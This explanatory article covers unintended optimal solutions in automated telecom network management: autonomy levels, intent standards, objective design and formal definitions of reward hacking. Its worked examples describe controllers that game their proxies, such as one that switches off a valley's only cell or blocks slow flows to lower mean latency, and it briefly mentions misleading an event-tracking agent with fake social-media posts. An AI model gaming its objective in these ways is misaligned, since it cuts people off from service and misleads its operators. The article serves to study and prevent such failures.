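# Unintended optimal solutions in automated network management and how operators keep control

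## What automated network management is and what counts as an unintended optimum

Automated network management is the use of software to monitor a communication network, decide what to change in it and make the change, with little or no human work. Telecom operators use it to route traffic, tune radio equipment, save electricity and repair faults, and cloud companies run much of their own infrastructure in a similar way. The software works towards an objective, which is a target a machine can act on, such as a numerical reward, a quantity to minimise, a set of limits or a written goal. An unintended optimum is a solution the software may find that scores best, or very well, on that objective but that the engineers did not want.

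### The work that software is taking over

An operator runs its equipment from a network operations centre (NOC), a control room where staff watch alarms and act on them remotely. According to TM Forum's *Level 4 industry blueprint* (2024), a guide from an industry association of operators and their suppliers, NOC work includes every planning, building, maintenance and optimisation task that does not require a site visit. Staff work out which alarms belong together and what caused them, choose a remedy, and then either apply it remotely or send a technician. *Artificial Intelligence (AI) for Network Operations* (Rokui, Li and colleagues, 2026), a working draft for the body that standardises internet protocols, lists routing problems, address conflicts, misconfigured or broken equipment, and cut fibres as common causes. Faults are harder to diagnose when they trigger alarms in a different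 layer of the network. For example, a weak optical signal can show up as lost data in the internet traffic it carries.

Operators automate mainly because of the volume of alarms. According to the award citation in TM Forum's *From ideas to impact* (2026), the operations centre at the Indonesian operator Indosat processes 126,000 anomalies a month, about three a minute, and software resolves over 80% of faults on its own.

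Four kinds of change come up again and again.

- Routing: the software moves traffic from a congested or failing link to another path.
- Radio parameters: it adjusts settings such as transmit power or the angle of an antenna. VietnamPlus' *Viettel ranks among world leaders in network operations automation capabilities* describes a Vietnamese system that finds areas of weak signal within hours and can retune the network for a major event in about two minutes, for a gain in capacity of just over 3%.
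- Cell sleep: a cell is the area that one piece of radio equipment covers, and at night many cells carry almost nothing, so the software powers them down. At the Danish operator TDC NET, Ericsson (2025), the Swedish equipment maker that built the system, reports about 5% less energy per gigabyte in the part of the network the project covered, or some 800 megawatt-hours in 2024.
- Fault repair: TM Forum's target is that software fixes whatever it can fix remotely, with a person reviewing certain repairs, and that for the rest it produces a diagnosis and a recommended remedy for the technician.

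### The closed loop

Nearly all of this automation works as a closed loop, in which the software measures the network, interprets the measurements, chooses an action, carries it out and measures again, with no person in between. 3GPP, which writes the standards for mobile networks, divides the loop into monitoring, analytics, decision and execution, and describes its purpose as bringing a measured value to the desired one. A thermostat does the same for a room's temperature. A loop corrects only what is measured, so if nobody measures whether people in a valley can make a call, whether they can has no influence on what the loop does next.

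Under certain weather conditions, the atmosphere bends radio signals and slows wireless broadband. NBN Co, which runs Australia's national broadband network, uses a closed-loop system to deal with this. According to Ericsson (2026), the system predicts the loss of speed, isolates the cause, generates and evaluates remedies, applies one and can roll it back, all without human intervention "in the standard operational flow".

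### Three kinds of controller

The controller is the software that makes the decision in the loop. Putting cells to sleep is a convenient task for comparing two of the three kinds of controller.

A rule-based optimiser follows instructions that engineers wrote. To use invented numbers, a rule might power a cell down when its traffic stays under 5% of capacity for fifteen minutes and a neighbouring cell has room for the remaining traffic, then power it back up when the neighbour's load passes 60%. Anyone can read that rule and predict what it will do, at least until several rules act on the same cell. More elaborate versions search many combinations of settings for the one that scores best, but engineers still wrote the scoring formula and chose which settings the search may change.

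Reinforcement learning (RL) replaces the rule with a reward that engineers write, such as one point for every kilowatt-hour saved minus ten for every dropped call. A training program then tries thousands of sleep patterns, typically in a simulator, and reinforces whatever raised the reward. The result is a controller whose behaviour nobody wrote down and few people can interpret. *Specification gaming* (Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues, 2020) gives an example from robotics. The designers of an experiment wanted a robot to stack a red Lego block on a blue one, and they rewarded it for the height of the red block's bottom face. The robot flipped the red block upside down, which raised the bottom face and earned the reward without stacking the blocks.

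An LLM agent is a large language model, the technology behind chatbots, that plans and acts through tools such as configuration interfaces. Deutsche Telekom uses one in its German mobile network, the RAN Guardian Agent ("RAN" stands for radio access network, the part that connects phones to masts). It consists of several cooperating agents built with Google's Gemini 2.5 model. One agent searches public sources, including online directories and social media, for upcoming events and estimates their location and size. Another checks whether nearby antennas can serve the expected crowd, watches the load in real time and recommends measures. A third carries out the measures, for instance by reallocating capacity or changing a configuration, and documents its actions and their results.

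The company says that work that used to take about an hour now takes a few minutes. It has published no error rate with that claim, and its description of the three steps does not mention a person approving changes. Approval may still be required, but an outsider cannot tell how much the agent is allowed to do alone.

### Levels of autonomy, and what a certificate covers

TM Forum has a scale for network automation, modelled on the one for self-driving cars. It splits operations into five activities and shows whether people or the system perform each one at each level.

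| Level | Carrying out changes | Awareness | Analysis | Decision | Setting the intent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, manual | people | people | people | people | people |
| 1, assisted | both | both | people | people | people |
| 2, partial | system | both | both | people | people |
| 3, conditional | system | system | both | both | people |
| 4, high | system | system | system | system | both |
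| 5, full | system | system | system | system | system |

An intent specifies the outcome the network should deliver, but not how to deliver it. The step from Level 3 to Level 4 matters most here because people still share in the decision at Level 3, whereas at Level 4 the system decides and people only specify the intent. At Level 4, a badly worded objective may therefore reach the network without an engineer seeing it first, which would not happen at Level 2.

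The industry is moving quickly but unevenly towards Level 4. TelecomTV's *Asia leads the way towards the autonomous, AI-native telco* (2026) reports figures that TM Forum's chief executive, Nik Willetts, gave at its Innovate Asia event in November 2026. He said Level 4 certifications had risen within a year from 15 at six service providers to 53 at 20, with 87% of them in Asia. Surveys of whole companies show far more modest results. In IBM's *Navigating autonomous networks*, 6% of providers said they ran highly autonomous networks. Telecoms Tech News' *Level 4 autonomous networks explained* (2026) cites a TM Forum survey in which 21% of respondents put themselves at Level 3 or above overall, up from 19% the year before.

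These figures are compatible because they count different things. A certificate covers one scenario, TM Forum's term for one kind of operation in one part of the network, such as fault management in the radio access network, so an operator with two certificates may run everything else at Level 2.

Digital Nasional Berhad (DNB), which runs a 5G network in Malaysia, shows how narrow the scope of a validation can be. In October 2025, Ericsson (2025) announced that DNB had become the first mobile network with a Level 4 validation for service assurance, the work of keeping service quality up to standard. The validation applied to a single service, throughput management, according to TelecomTV's *DNB and Ericsson secure TM Forum’s world-first validation of Level 4 autonomy*. TeleSemana's *DNB y Ericsson obtienen de TM Forum una validación de nivel 4* (2026) reported a further validation on 17 November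 2026, for fault management in the radio network. TM Forum assessed five categories of fault and validated three: equipment, communications and environmental. Voice&Data calls the result a "partial" validation. DNB says that these three categories make up 98% of its day-to-day incidents. That is a strong figure, but it measures how often faults occur, not how much damage they do, and a rare kind of fault can still cause a citywide outage.

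The checks required for a certificate have changed over time. Operators first assessed their own levels by questionnaire, and the German test laboratory EANTC wondered in its *Release of the Autonomous Networks Level 4 Industry Blueprint* whether they would answer conservatively or with marketing in mind. TM Forum's *DTW Ignite* (2025) describes an independent audit of these self-evaluations, in place since 2025. In March 2026, TM Forum (2026) added tests on live networks for operators in China.

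A Level 4 validation is therefore decent evidence that a system does a particular job largely by itself, but not that the job was well specified. TM Forum covers trust in a separate certification. Level 4 also doesn't mean that the system runs without human staff. Telecoms Tech News cites research by the firm TeckNexus, which found that none of the 50 operators it tracks had removed the human reviewer from exception handling. For any Level 4 claim, Telecoms Tech News suggests asking which cases count as non-standard, how often they occur and who is on duty when they do.

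### What counts as an unintended optimum

Suppose an operator sets its controller to minimize energy use while keeping the rate of dropped calls (calls that connect and then break off) below 0.5%. One hillside cell provides the only coverage for a sparsely populated valley, and the controller puts it to sleep every night. Energy use falls, and so does the dropped-call rate, slightly, because phones in the valley have no signal and calls that never connect don't count as dropped. This is an excellent solution to the objective as written, but no engineer would have approved it, because it leaves people in the valley unable to phone for an ambulance at night.

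AI researchers call this specification gaming, which Krakovna and colleagues define as behaviour that "satisfies the literal specification of an objective without achieving the intended outcome". They attribute it to how people specified the task, not to a flaw in the learning algorithm. The valley controller, for example, correctly optimised the objective it was given.

Under this definition, an action counts as an unintended optimum if it scored well on the objective as written and the engineers would have refused it if asked. The second condition is hypothetical because, in the standard flow at Level 4, nobody asks the engineers.

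The test separates the valley from three other ways in which a network can end up in the same trouble.

A software bug is the easiest problem to distinguish from an unintended optimum. Suppose the controller picks a sensible cell to power down, but mixed-up identifiers send the command to a busy cell in the town centre, and hundreds of calls drop. The engineers would have refused this action too, but it scored terribly. Correcting the code would fix this problem but not the one in the valley.

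A wrong diagnosis occurs when the controller misidentifies the cause of a problem. For example, a corroded connector causes more dropped calls at one site, but the software attributes them to interference and turns down the neighbouring cell. The score does not improve, and an engineer looking at the same alarms might well have approved the change. Wrong diagnoses are probably much more common than unintended optima. Indosat's citation gives a diagnostic accuracy of more than 90%; if that applies to all 126,000 monthly anomalies, it still allows for several thousand wrong diagnoses a month.

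The two questions are not quite enough to rule out an attack, which involves an outsider with their own aims. Suppose someone floods social media with announcements of a fake concert, and an agent like RAN Guardian shifts capacity to an empty field. The action scored well on the information the agent had, and the engineers would have refused it had they known. This case is different because someone tampered with the information. The test therefore applies only when both the objective and the measurements are the operator's own.

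The categories can overlap. Krakovna and colleagues describe a simulated robot that was supposed to learn to walk but instead hooked its legs together and slid along the ground, thanks to an error in the simulator's physics. They still count this as specification gaming because the designers had wrongly assumed that the simulator was sound. The equivalent in a network would be a controller that has learned to steer traffic to wherever a faulty counter fails to register dropped calls. An operator would have to deal with both the bug in the counter and the steering, which is an unintended optimum. Real incidents can be even harder to classify. The Kiro outage at Amazon Web Services, which involved an AI coding agent, could count as an unintended optimum or as a case of excess permission.

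Whether a solution is surprising doesn't determine whether it counts as an unintended optimum. In 2016, the Go program AlphaGo astonished human experts with Move 37 in a game against the champion Lee Sedol, but the move was entirely welcome and proved pivotal. Similarly, a network controller might put to sleep a cell that everybody thought essential, and the neighbouring cells might carry its traffic with no loss to anyone. Engineers who saw the measurements would approve of the change. An operator that forbade every unexpected action would lose much of the benefit it bought the optimiser for.

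Krakovna and colleagues put welcome and unwelcome surprises on one spectrum and concede that they have no objective way to tell them apart. Asking what the engineers would have refused still depends on the judgement of particular people, who may disagree. The team with the energy budget might accept a slower network at night that the team answering complaints would refuse. Hindsight can also distort the answer, because after an outage people tend to be sure they would have said no. It is fairer to ask what the engineers would have said beforehand if they had been shown the action and its foreseeable effects. An operator also has to decide in advance whose refusal counts.

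## Turning what operators want into an objective a machine can pursue

At Level 4, the engineers who have the authority to reject a change rarely see it before it happens, so the objective has to account for whatever they would have objected to. Writing that objective takes several steps, often done by different people. Management sets a business goal, such as cutting the radio network's electricity bill by a tenth without annoying customers. A planner turns that into an intent, such as using as little power as possible in one district at night while keeping phones fast. Someone then picks key performance indicators (KPIs), the routinely measured figures that will stand for "power" and "fast", such as kilowatt-hours per cell and average download speed. Finally, an engineer converts the KPIs into a form a controller can use: a reward for reinforcement learning, a set of constraints for an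 optimiser, or written instructions for an LLM agent.

Each step in turning what an operator wants into an objective can lose part of the original goal. "Without annoying customers" covers a farmer who can't phone the vet at night, but "average download speed" leaves him out, just as the dropped-call rate left out the people in the valley. A KPI used this way is a proxy, a measurable quantity that stands in for what the operator cares about.

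### What an intent contains

*Intent-Based Networking* (RFC 9315; Clemm, Ciavaglia and colleagues, 2022) defines intent as a set of operational goals and outcomes, stated "without specifying how to achieve or implement them". Telling the network to build a tunnel from A to B over path P is therefore not an intent, because it dictates the path. Neither is a rule that raises an alert when a link gets too busy. The document comes from the Internet Research Task Force and is not a formal standard, but its examples are good models for anyone writing instructions for a controller.

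One operator instruction is to avoid a particular vendor's equipment even if service gets worse, which states both the goal and what may be sacrificed for it. Another is to maximise utilisation even if latency and packet loss increase, but only until service has deteriorated by 20% from its historical mean. This sets a limit, but "historical mean" still needs a definition. If the software calculates the mean from recent months only, latency can rise by 19%, become the new normal and rise by 19% again. After four rounds, latency has doubled without breaking the rule.

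The standard for mobile networks is stricter about form. 3GPP wrote it as TS 28.312, and the European standards institute ETSI publishes it. ETSI's *Intent driven management services for mobile networks* (2026) requires that a machine can interpret an intent without ambiguity and that network data can show whether the network has fulfilled it. An intent consists of one or more expectations, and each expectation combines an object, targets and contexts. With invented values, an expectation for saving energy at night might look like this:

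| Part | What it specifies | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Object | the part of the network concerned | radio network, northern district |
| Target | a name, a condition and a value | energy consumption, at most, 900 kWh a night |
| Target | a name, a condition and a value | average download speed, above, 5 Mbps |
| Context | the circumstances in which the targets apply | time, between, 1 and 5 a.m. |

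Targets and contexts have the same three-part structure, so a careless author can confuse them. Suppose an operator wants fewer than 2% of radio links to fail when the load exceeds 50%. ETSI warns that unless the author marks the load as a context, the software could treat both figures as goals. It might then try to raise the load above 50%.

TM Forum's intent model also consists of a list of expectations, but it uses the word "target" differently. According to 3GPP's *Intent Life Cycle Management*, which maps the two models onto each other, TM Forum's "target" corresponds to 3GPP's object, and 3GPP's targets correspond to TM Forum's "property parameters". Two teams may therefore agree on "the target" when the one using TM Forum's model means a district and the one using 3GPP's means a number of kilowatt-hours.

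For energy saving, ETSI pairs an energy target with service targets such as throughput and latency. Coverage belongs to a separate kind of expectation, with measures such as average signal strength, so a planner who follows the energy-saving example exactly sets no target for coverage.

The standard also provides for a feasibility check, in which the software reports whether it can meet an intent and, if not, which targets are the problem. This helps operators find unachievable targets, but it doesn't catch an intent that the software can meet in a way the operator didn't want. Switching off a valley's only cell makes an energy target easier to meet, so the intent passes. Two other functions come closer to what an engineer needs. Before committing to an intent, the operator can ask for the best achievable combinations of, say, energy use and speed, without the network acting on the request.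 Once the intent is running, the operator can ask which base stations the software changed to fulfil it. The standard recommends both functions but doesn't require them.

### From a sentence to a controller

Language models can now do much of this translation. *Agentic AI for Intent Management and Control in Autonomous Communication Networks* (Demirel, Wang and Soldati, 2026) describes a system from Ericsson with three parts. A language model converts a sentence into a template with separate fields for objectives, constraints and requirements. An optimiser turns the template into a mathematical problem: minimise f(ω) subject to gᵢ(ω) ≤ bᵢ, where ω stands for the controller's adjustable settings, f for the objective and each gᵢ for a quantity that must not exceed its limit bᵢ. The controller then makes the actual decisions, at least once a millisecond in the test case.

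In a test on 1,000 synthetic intents, the language model always filled in the template in the correct format, and it got the meaning right 92.0% of the time. The other 80 intents would pass any format check but give the network the wrong instructions. An LLM agent that works directly from written instructions has no template to check, so the wording of those instructions matters more.

Even a perfect translation leaves open how to combine several goals.

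### Weighted sums, and a network of four cells

The simplest method is to add the goals up:

score = w₁·g₁ + w₂·g₂ + … + wₙ·gₙ

Each g measures one goal and each weight w determines how much it counts. In *Cells on Autopilot*, Illian, Khalili and colleagues (2026) train a controller this way to adjust the thresholds by which idle phones choose a cell. Their reward adds up total throughput, evenness of throughput between cells, and throughput per user, with weights that sum to one. They also scale the per-user term by the number of active users, because otherwise the controller might serve a few phones very well and neglect the rest. These goals conflicted in a simulation of a large area, where one set of thresholds balanced the load slightly better than another but delivered less throughput.

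A weighted sum combines several goals into the single number that standard learning algorithms are designed to use, and people can debate the weights because they act as exchange rates between the goals. The drawback is that gains on some goals can make up for a loss on any other.

Take an invented network of four cells, A to D, that draw 1,000 W each when awake and nothing when asleep. A and C have to stay awake, so the controller decides only about B and D. B is a city cell, and if it sleeps, its neighbours cover the area and the network drops just 0.1% of its traffic. D is an isolated rural cell. Putting it to sleep drops 0.2% of traffic and ends all coverage there, including for emergency calls. The engineers want B asleep and D awake, and they write:

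score = % of power saved − w × % of traffic dropped

Each sleeping cell saves 25% of the power. Putting B to sleep improves the score when 25 is more than 0.1w, that is, when w is below 250. Putting D to sleep improves it when 25 is more than 0.2w, or when w is below 125. The controller therefore picks the wanted result only if w is between 125 and 250. Below that range it also switches off the village's cell, and above it no cell sleeps. The table gives the scores for some values of w, with the best score in bold. In the last two columns, D's share of traffic has fallen to 0.05%, perhaps because the summer visitors have gone home.

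| Cells asleep | w = 100 | w = 200 | w = 300 | w = 200, D at 0.05% | w = 300, D at 0.05% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 0 | 0 | **0** | 0 | 0 |
| B | 15 | **5** | −5 | 5 | −5 |
| D | 5 | −15 | −35 | 15 | **10** |
| B and D | **20** | −10 | −40 | **20** | 5 |

At 0.05%, no weight gives the wanted result. D now saves as much power as B and drops less traffic, so it is the better cell to switch off on the two measured figures. At weights between 250 and 500, the controller does the reverse of what the engineers want. It keeps B awake, though the neighbours could replace it, and switches off the village's cell. A weight of 200 used to protect the village only because enough people there were using their phones; the score did not include coverage. The result changed between summer and autumn even though nobody changed the objective, which is one reason to review objectives periodically.

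A second weakness of weighted sums is that they can rule out a good compromise, even when the measurements are good. Suppose three settings save 0%, 20% and 50% of the power and drop 0%, 0.5% and 1% of the traffic, and the score is the percentage of power saved minus w times the percentage of traffic dropped. Everyone may prefer the middle setting, but it doesn't score best at any weight. The third setting scores best when w is below 50, and the first does when w is above 50.

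### Hard constraints

If the four-cell objective also requires D to stay awake, the only remaining choice is whether B sleeps. Putting B to sleep improves the score for every w below 250, whatever D's share of traffic. The constraint works because it accounts for coverage, which the score left out. A limit on dropped traffic wouldn't have helped. Under a 0.1% cap, the optimizer could still have switched off D alone, which drops 0.05%.

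The simplest way to enforce such a constraint is to make the forbidden action unavailable to the controller. *Adaptive Dynamic Programming for Energy-Efficient Base Station Cell Switching* (Luo, Xu and colleagues, 2023), a Samsung study, does this in a simulated base station with five cells per sector. The controller cannot switch off the cell with the lowest frequency, which reaches furthest. For the other cells, it predicts the effect of each on/off combination and picks the one that uses the least power while keeping service quality above a threshold.

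The constrained controller was compared with a simple rule that switches cells off at low load. When allowed to switch off up to four cells, the rule cut average power from 2,141 W to 1,702 W, but service quality, measured as the share of cells without congestion, fell from 98.0% to 68.7%. Under the same limit, the controller used 1,711 W, nine watts more than the rule, and kept quality at 98.0%. This measure counts only active cells, so it wouldn't fall if an area lost coverage entirely, and only the always-on cell guards against that.

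Taking actions away doesn't work for a limit on something that accumulates, such as packets lost over a day, because no single action breaks it. The usual formulation is a constrained Markov decision process. A Markov decision process is a model of step-by-step decisions in which the next state depends only on the current state and the action taken. The constrained version adds a limit:

maximise J(π) subject to C(π) ≤ d

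Here π is the controller's policy (its way of choosing actions), J the long-run reward, C the long-run cost, such as the average share of packets lost, and d the limit. Training usually handles the limit with a Lagrange multiplier λ, a price on breaking it:

maximise J(π) − λ·(C(π) − d)

After each round, the training program raises λ if C was above d and lowers it, though never below zero, if C was below d. Engineers can therefore specify a limit in units they understand, such as 1% of packets, and let the training program set λ. If they fix λ instead, the objective becomes a weighted sum again. In either case, the limit applies to C as they defined it, so if C is the network-wide average of lost traffic, it can be 0.2% while one valley loses all of its traffic.

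### Strict priorities

With a strict priority order, which mathematicians call lexicographic, the controller first finds the actions that are best for the most important goal and uses the next goal only to choose among them:

A₁ = the actions with the best g₁, A₂ = the actions in A₁ with the best g₂, and so on

ETSI lets operators list targets in order of importance, so that the software can give up the less important ones when targets conflict. Demirel and colleagues also rank goals, arguing that energy targets must not compromise service targets because a network exists to provide connectivity. Ranking is appealing because nobody has to set a rate of exchange between goals, such as how many kilowatt-hours an emergency call is worth.

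The drawback is that the smallest gain on the first goal beats any gain on the second. If "drop as little traffic as possible" comes first in the four-cell network, B stays awake because putting it to sleep would drop 0.1% of the traffic, and power consumption doesn't fall at all. Operators can avoid this by setting a level that counts as good enough for each of the higher goals. "Keep coverage everywhere, then keep dropped traffic below 0.15%, then save power" puts B to sleep and leaves D awake. In practice, a workable priority order looks much like a ranked set of constraints.

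### One policy for many weightings

A controller trained on one weighted sum has its weights built in, and if the operator changes its mind, training starts again. Multi-objective reinforcement learning avoids this by keeping the goals separate during training and giving the controller the weighting as an input:

for every ω between 0 and 1, π(ω) maximises ω·g₁ + (1 − ω)·g₂

Demirel and colleagues use this for link adaptation, the choice of how much data to pack into each radio transmission. The two goals are to get more data through and to use few radio resources. A low ω produces transmissions that carry less data and rarely fail, while a higher ω packs in more data but makes it more likely that a transmission has to be repeated. The optimiser adjusts ω separately for each service every half second to a second.

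In 100 simulations, a single adaptable policy handled two services, one that needed reliability and a streaming service that needed speed. For the reliable service, the median share of failed transmissions was 0.39%, compared with 0.91% for a conventional controller set up for reliability and 6.29% for one trained by reinforcement learning specifically for reliability. For streaming, the median rate was 23.21 Mbps, practically the same as the 23.01 Mbps of a controller trained for throughput alone. In this simulation, the adaptable policy could replace two specialised ones with no apparent loss of performance.

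This flexibility lets an operator see the trade-off before choosing a point. However, the operator can choose only among points that are optimal for some weighting of the goals in the reward. In the four-cell network, when D's share of traffic is 0.05%, the desired result is not one of these points, so no value of ω will produce it. In Ericsson's system, software adjusts ω, so the engineers control the trade-off only through the limits they put in the intent.

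### Guarantees over time need a memory

Service guarantees are often averages, such as no more than 1% of packets lost over an hour. Whether the controller can lose another packet without breaking the guarantee depends on how many it has already lost, so the right decision at one moment can be wrong at another with the same traffic, signal quality and equipment asleep. The usual reward in reinforcement learning is Markovian, meaning that it depends only on the present state and action, so a given action earns the same reward at both moments.

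A reward machine supplies the missing memory. It is a small automaton, a set of states with rules for moving between them, that runs alongside the network and determines part of the reward. Levina, Pappas and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning with Reward Machines for Sleep Control in Mobile Networks*, a study from Linköping University and Ericsson, use one machine for lost packets and another for minimum throughput. Each has states numbered from 0 to L, and the number works like a running debt. At every step:

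1. The software calculates the violation ρ. For lost packets, this is the observed loss rate minus the allowed one.
2. It multiplies ρ by L, rounds the result to a whole number and moves the machine up or down by that many states, but never below 0 or above L.
3. In state l, the machine adds −l/L to the reward.

The full reward is the share of power saved minus the two debts. The memoryless reward that Levina and colleagues use for comparison subtracts only the current step's violations.

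Suppose the limit is 1% and L is 100. A step with 4% loss moves the machine from state 0 to state 3, which adds a penalty of 0.03. If the next step has exactly 1% loss, the memoryless reward contains no penalty for lost packets, but the machine is still in state 3 and adds another 0.03. Each loss-free step then lowers the state by one. The controller also receives the state as an input, so it can learn to use sleep more aggressively when the state is 0 and more cautiously when it is high. Good service can bring the state back to 0 but no lower, so it can't offset later losses.

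The experiment simulated one base station with four radio units. Each could stay awake or sleep for one of four durations, from 71 microseconds to a second, which makes 5⁴ = 625 combinations. The same learning algorithm trained controllers on four rewards: a deep machine with L = 100, a shallow one with L = 10, the memoryless reward, and a version with Lagrange multipliers. The controller trained with the deep machine saved the most energy while running close to the service limits. It mostly chose the longest sleep, but used shorter ones when needed and changed modes more often than any other controller. The memoryless controller tended to alternate between the longest sleep and staying awake.

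The shallow machine produced an even more cautious controller than the Lagrange multipliers did. Levina and colleagues attribute the difference between the two machines to the richer history that a deep one can record. Rounding may also contribute. With L = 10 and a limit of 1%, a step with 8% loss moves the machine up by one state, but a loss-free step gives −0.1, which rounds to 0. The machine therefore never moves back down, and the controller can't make up for earlier loss.

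The top state could also cause a problem for anyone who copies the design. The paper calls this state terminal, and under its general definition a machine in a terminal state gives a reward of zero. If the software follows that definition literally, the penalty stops when service is at its worst.

This evidence is promising but narrow, because meeting an hour-long guarantee on a live network is much harder than the simulated task. Each simulated episode lasted 30 steps under constant conditions, and the training discounted the future so steeply that a reward three steps ahead counted for less than 1% of an immediate one.

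### What constraints cost

A constraint protects only against behaviour that somebody anticipated. *Specification Gaming and a Constrained Reinforcement Learning Mitigation in a Cleaning Gridworld* (Osei, 2026) illustrates this with a simulated cleaning robot that can carry dirt to a bin or cover it with a rug. The robot earns a reward for every square that doesn't look dirty to a simple sensor. Trained on that reward alone, it reached a near-perfect score without delivering any dirt to the bin. Osei then added a fixed penalty for covering dirt and for holding any at the end. The retrained robot used no rugs and delivered two of the four pieces of dirt, but it finished with a third in its grip, because a fixed penalty discourages a behaviour without ruling it out. The retrained robot had also trained for longer and learned from demonstrations of honest cleaning, so the penalty may not explain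 all of the improvement.

For this small world, Osei proves an exact relation:

sensor reward = true reward + cost

So if the designer caps the cost at K, the true reward is at most K below the sensor reward. The proof works because only three things can have happened to dirt that no longer shows on the sensor, and the cost covers both of the bad ones. Nobody has a complete list like that for a mobile network. An engineer who remembers to account for the village may forget the lift alarm that dials out over the same cell.

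Constraints can also conflict. ETSI gives the example of a target for high throughput and a target for low interference, where improving one makes the other worse. Such conflicts can arise within a single expectation, between expectations or between separate intents. Conflicts between intents are probably the hardest to foresee, since different teams may have written the intents.

In the worst case, no action meets all the conditions. Suppose management adds to the four-cell objective that the network must save at least 30% of its power. With D awake, the controller can save at most 25%, so it can't satisfy both conditions. Training with a Lagrange multiplier would keep raising the penalty without showing that the conditions conflict. A feasibility check before training would detect the conflict, and the operator could then change, suspend or delete the intent.

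An intent can also become impossible to meet when conditions change. Demirel and colleagues tested this with an instruction to maximise the throughput of the whole cell and give streaming users at least 7 Mbps "when possible". When the network persistently missed that rate, the language model lowered the minimum by 39%, to 4.25 Mbps, and the cell's total throughput rose by 7.0% compared with enforcing the original figure. Many operators would approve of that change, but the words "when possible" allowed the software to make it, and the same words would be disastrous in an instruction about emergency coverage.

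So whoever writes the constraints also has to specify which ones the software may relax, how far and in what order. ETSI allows a priority for each target, and Ericsson's template lets the writer specify which requirements may be relaxed and within what bounds. For the four cells, the software must relax the 30% target first and never relax the village coverage requirement.

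## Why the best-scoring solution can be one the engineers did not want

An objective can have sensible priorities and firm limits and still reward the wrong action because of how an average is calculated. An invented network has 1,000 flows, each a single stream of data between two points, such as a video call. On 990 of them the latency, or delay, is 20 milliseconds (ms). The other ten cross a faulty stretch of the network and take 500 ms. The operator has set its controller to minimise mean latency. The controller can either block the ten slow flows or move them to a healthy path, where they would take 60 ms but use capacity that the others need, which adds a millisecond to the latency of every other flow.

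| Action | 990 flows | 10 flows | Mean latency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 20 ms | 500 ms | 24.8 ms |
| Repair | 21 ms | 60 ms | 21.39 ms |
| Block the slow flows | 20 ms | no service | **20.0 ms** |

The repair gives a mean latency of (990 × 21 + 10 × 60) / 1,000 = 21.39 ms. Blocking the ten flows gives a mean of exactly 20 ms, because blocked flows have no latency to measure and the other 990 are at 20 ms. The controller therefore cuts off ten customers, and the operator's dashboard shows mean latency falling by almost a fifth.

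Switching to a different statistic doesn't solve this on its own. The highest latency of any flow is 500 ms at the start, 60 ms after the repair and 20 ms after blocking, so blocking still scores best. On the 99th percentile, the latency that 99% of flows stay within, the repair scores worst, at 21 ms compared with 20 ms for doing nothing.

Counting the blocked flows reverses the ranking when the penalty for each is large enough. If each blocked flow enters the mean as P milliseconds, blocking scores 19.8 + 0.01 × P, which is worse than the repair for any P above 159. At P = 500, blocking scores 24.8, the same as doing nothing. If the operator counts each blocked flow as a one-second timeout, blocking scores 29.8.

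A limit on blocking works less well. Suppose the operator keeps the old mean as the score but requires that at least 99.9% of flows get service. The controller can no longer block all ten flows, but it can carry out the repair and then block one of them, which lowers the mean from 21.39 to 21.35 ms and needlessly leaves one customer without service.

### Hackable proxies and hacked ones

Researchers in reinforcement learning call this reward hacking. A formal definition comes from Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*. They take two reward functions, which here are the proxy J₁ and the true objective J₂, and a set of policies that a controller could follow. The pair is hackable if the set contains policies π and π′ such that

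J₁(π) < J₁(π′) and J₂(π) > J₂(π′)

Switching from π to π′ then raises the proxy but lowers the true objective. In the example, π is the repair and π′ is blocking.

Very few proxies are unhackable under this definition. When a controller can choose among all policies, including ones that act partly at random, Skalse and colleagues prove that a proxy is unhackable only if it ranks every policy in the same order as the true objective, or if one of the two gives every policy the same score. Suppose, for example, that the KPI and the true objective agree on the best policy, which scores 100 on both, and on the worst, which scores 0 on both. A third policy scores 60 on the KPI and 40 on the true objective. A controller that tosses a coin and runs the best policy on heads and the worst on tails scores 50 on both, on average. Switching from the coin toss to the third policy raises the KPI from 50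 to 60 and lowers the true objective from 50 to 40. A mixture like this exists for any policy on which the two scores differ, even slightly. Considering only high-scoring policies doesn't remove the problem.

Shortening the list of policies can make an unhackable proxy possible. For any finite list with at least two policies that behave differently, some proxy is unhackable without copying the true ranking. The paper's example is a household robot that can clean any combination of three rooms, each worth the same to the owner. Rewarding it for cleaning the attic and the bedroom is safe, but rewarding it for the attic alone isn't, because cleaning only the attic then scores higher than cleaning both the bedroom and the kitchen. Roughly, a proxy can safely leave things out if together they matter no more than any single thing it keeps. An operator could apply this test to a controller that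 picks from a dozen approved configurations, but many KPI lists would fail it because they omit emergency coverage, which matters more than most of what they include.

So an operator with a working manual policy learns little by asking whether its KPI is hackable, since the answer is nearly always yes. The definition also counts a pair as hackable even if no training program would ever find the offending policy, and Skalse and colleagues say that hackability is "far from a guarantee of hacking". But a controller that beats the engineers on the KPI may have done so by moving from π to π′, and the operator can't tell from the KPI whether it did.

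The second definition starts from the manual policy. Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, observe that people choose a proxy because it tracks the real goal under normal behaviour. They therefore require a positive correlation r between proxy and true reward in the situations that a trusted "base policy" encounters. Reward hacking occurs when a controller optimised for the proxy does worse on the true objective than the base policy:

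J(π, R) < J(π_base, R)

where R is the true reward. This gives an operator a usable threshold, provided that somebody records how the manual policy performs on things the KPI leaves out, such as complaints or test calls from remote sites. If the controller falls below that record, the operator would do better to go back to the engineers' way of working.

The threshold is lower than the one engineers would set, though. Suppose the manual policy leaves the ten slow flows at 500 ms until a technician arrives, and the controller repairs nine and blocks the tenth. The controller's result may well be better on balance, so it wouldn't count as reward hacking in this sense. It is still an unintended optimum, because the engineers would have refused to cut off the tenth customer.

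Laidlaw and colleagues also prove how far a controller can stray from the base policy before the proxy stops being informative:

true gain ≥ (1/r) × (proxy gain − √((1 − r²) × χ²))

Both gains are measured relative to the base policy, in standard deviations. χ² measures how much the controller differs from the base policy in the situations it encounters and the actions it takes in them. Suppose r is 0.8 and the controller gains one standard deviation on the proxy. If χ² is 1, the true objective improves by at least half a standard deviation. If χ² is 4, the bound drops to −0.25, so the same proxy gain no longer guarantees an improvement. If the controller does something the base policy never did, such as blocking a paying customer's traffic, χ² is infinite. Calculating r requires some measurement of the true objective, so an operator would have to estimate r from cases that engineers have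 judged.

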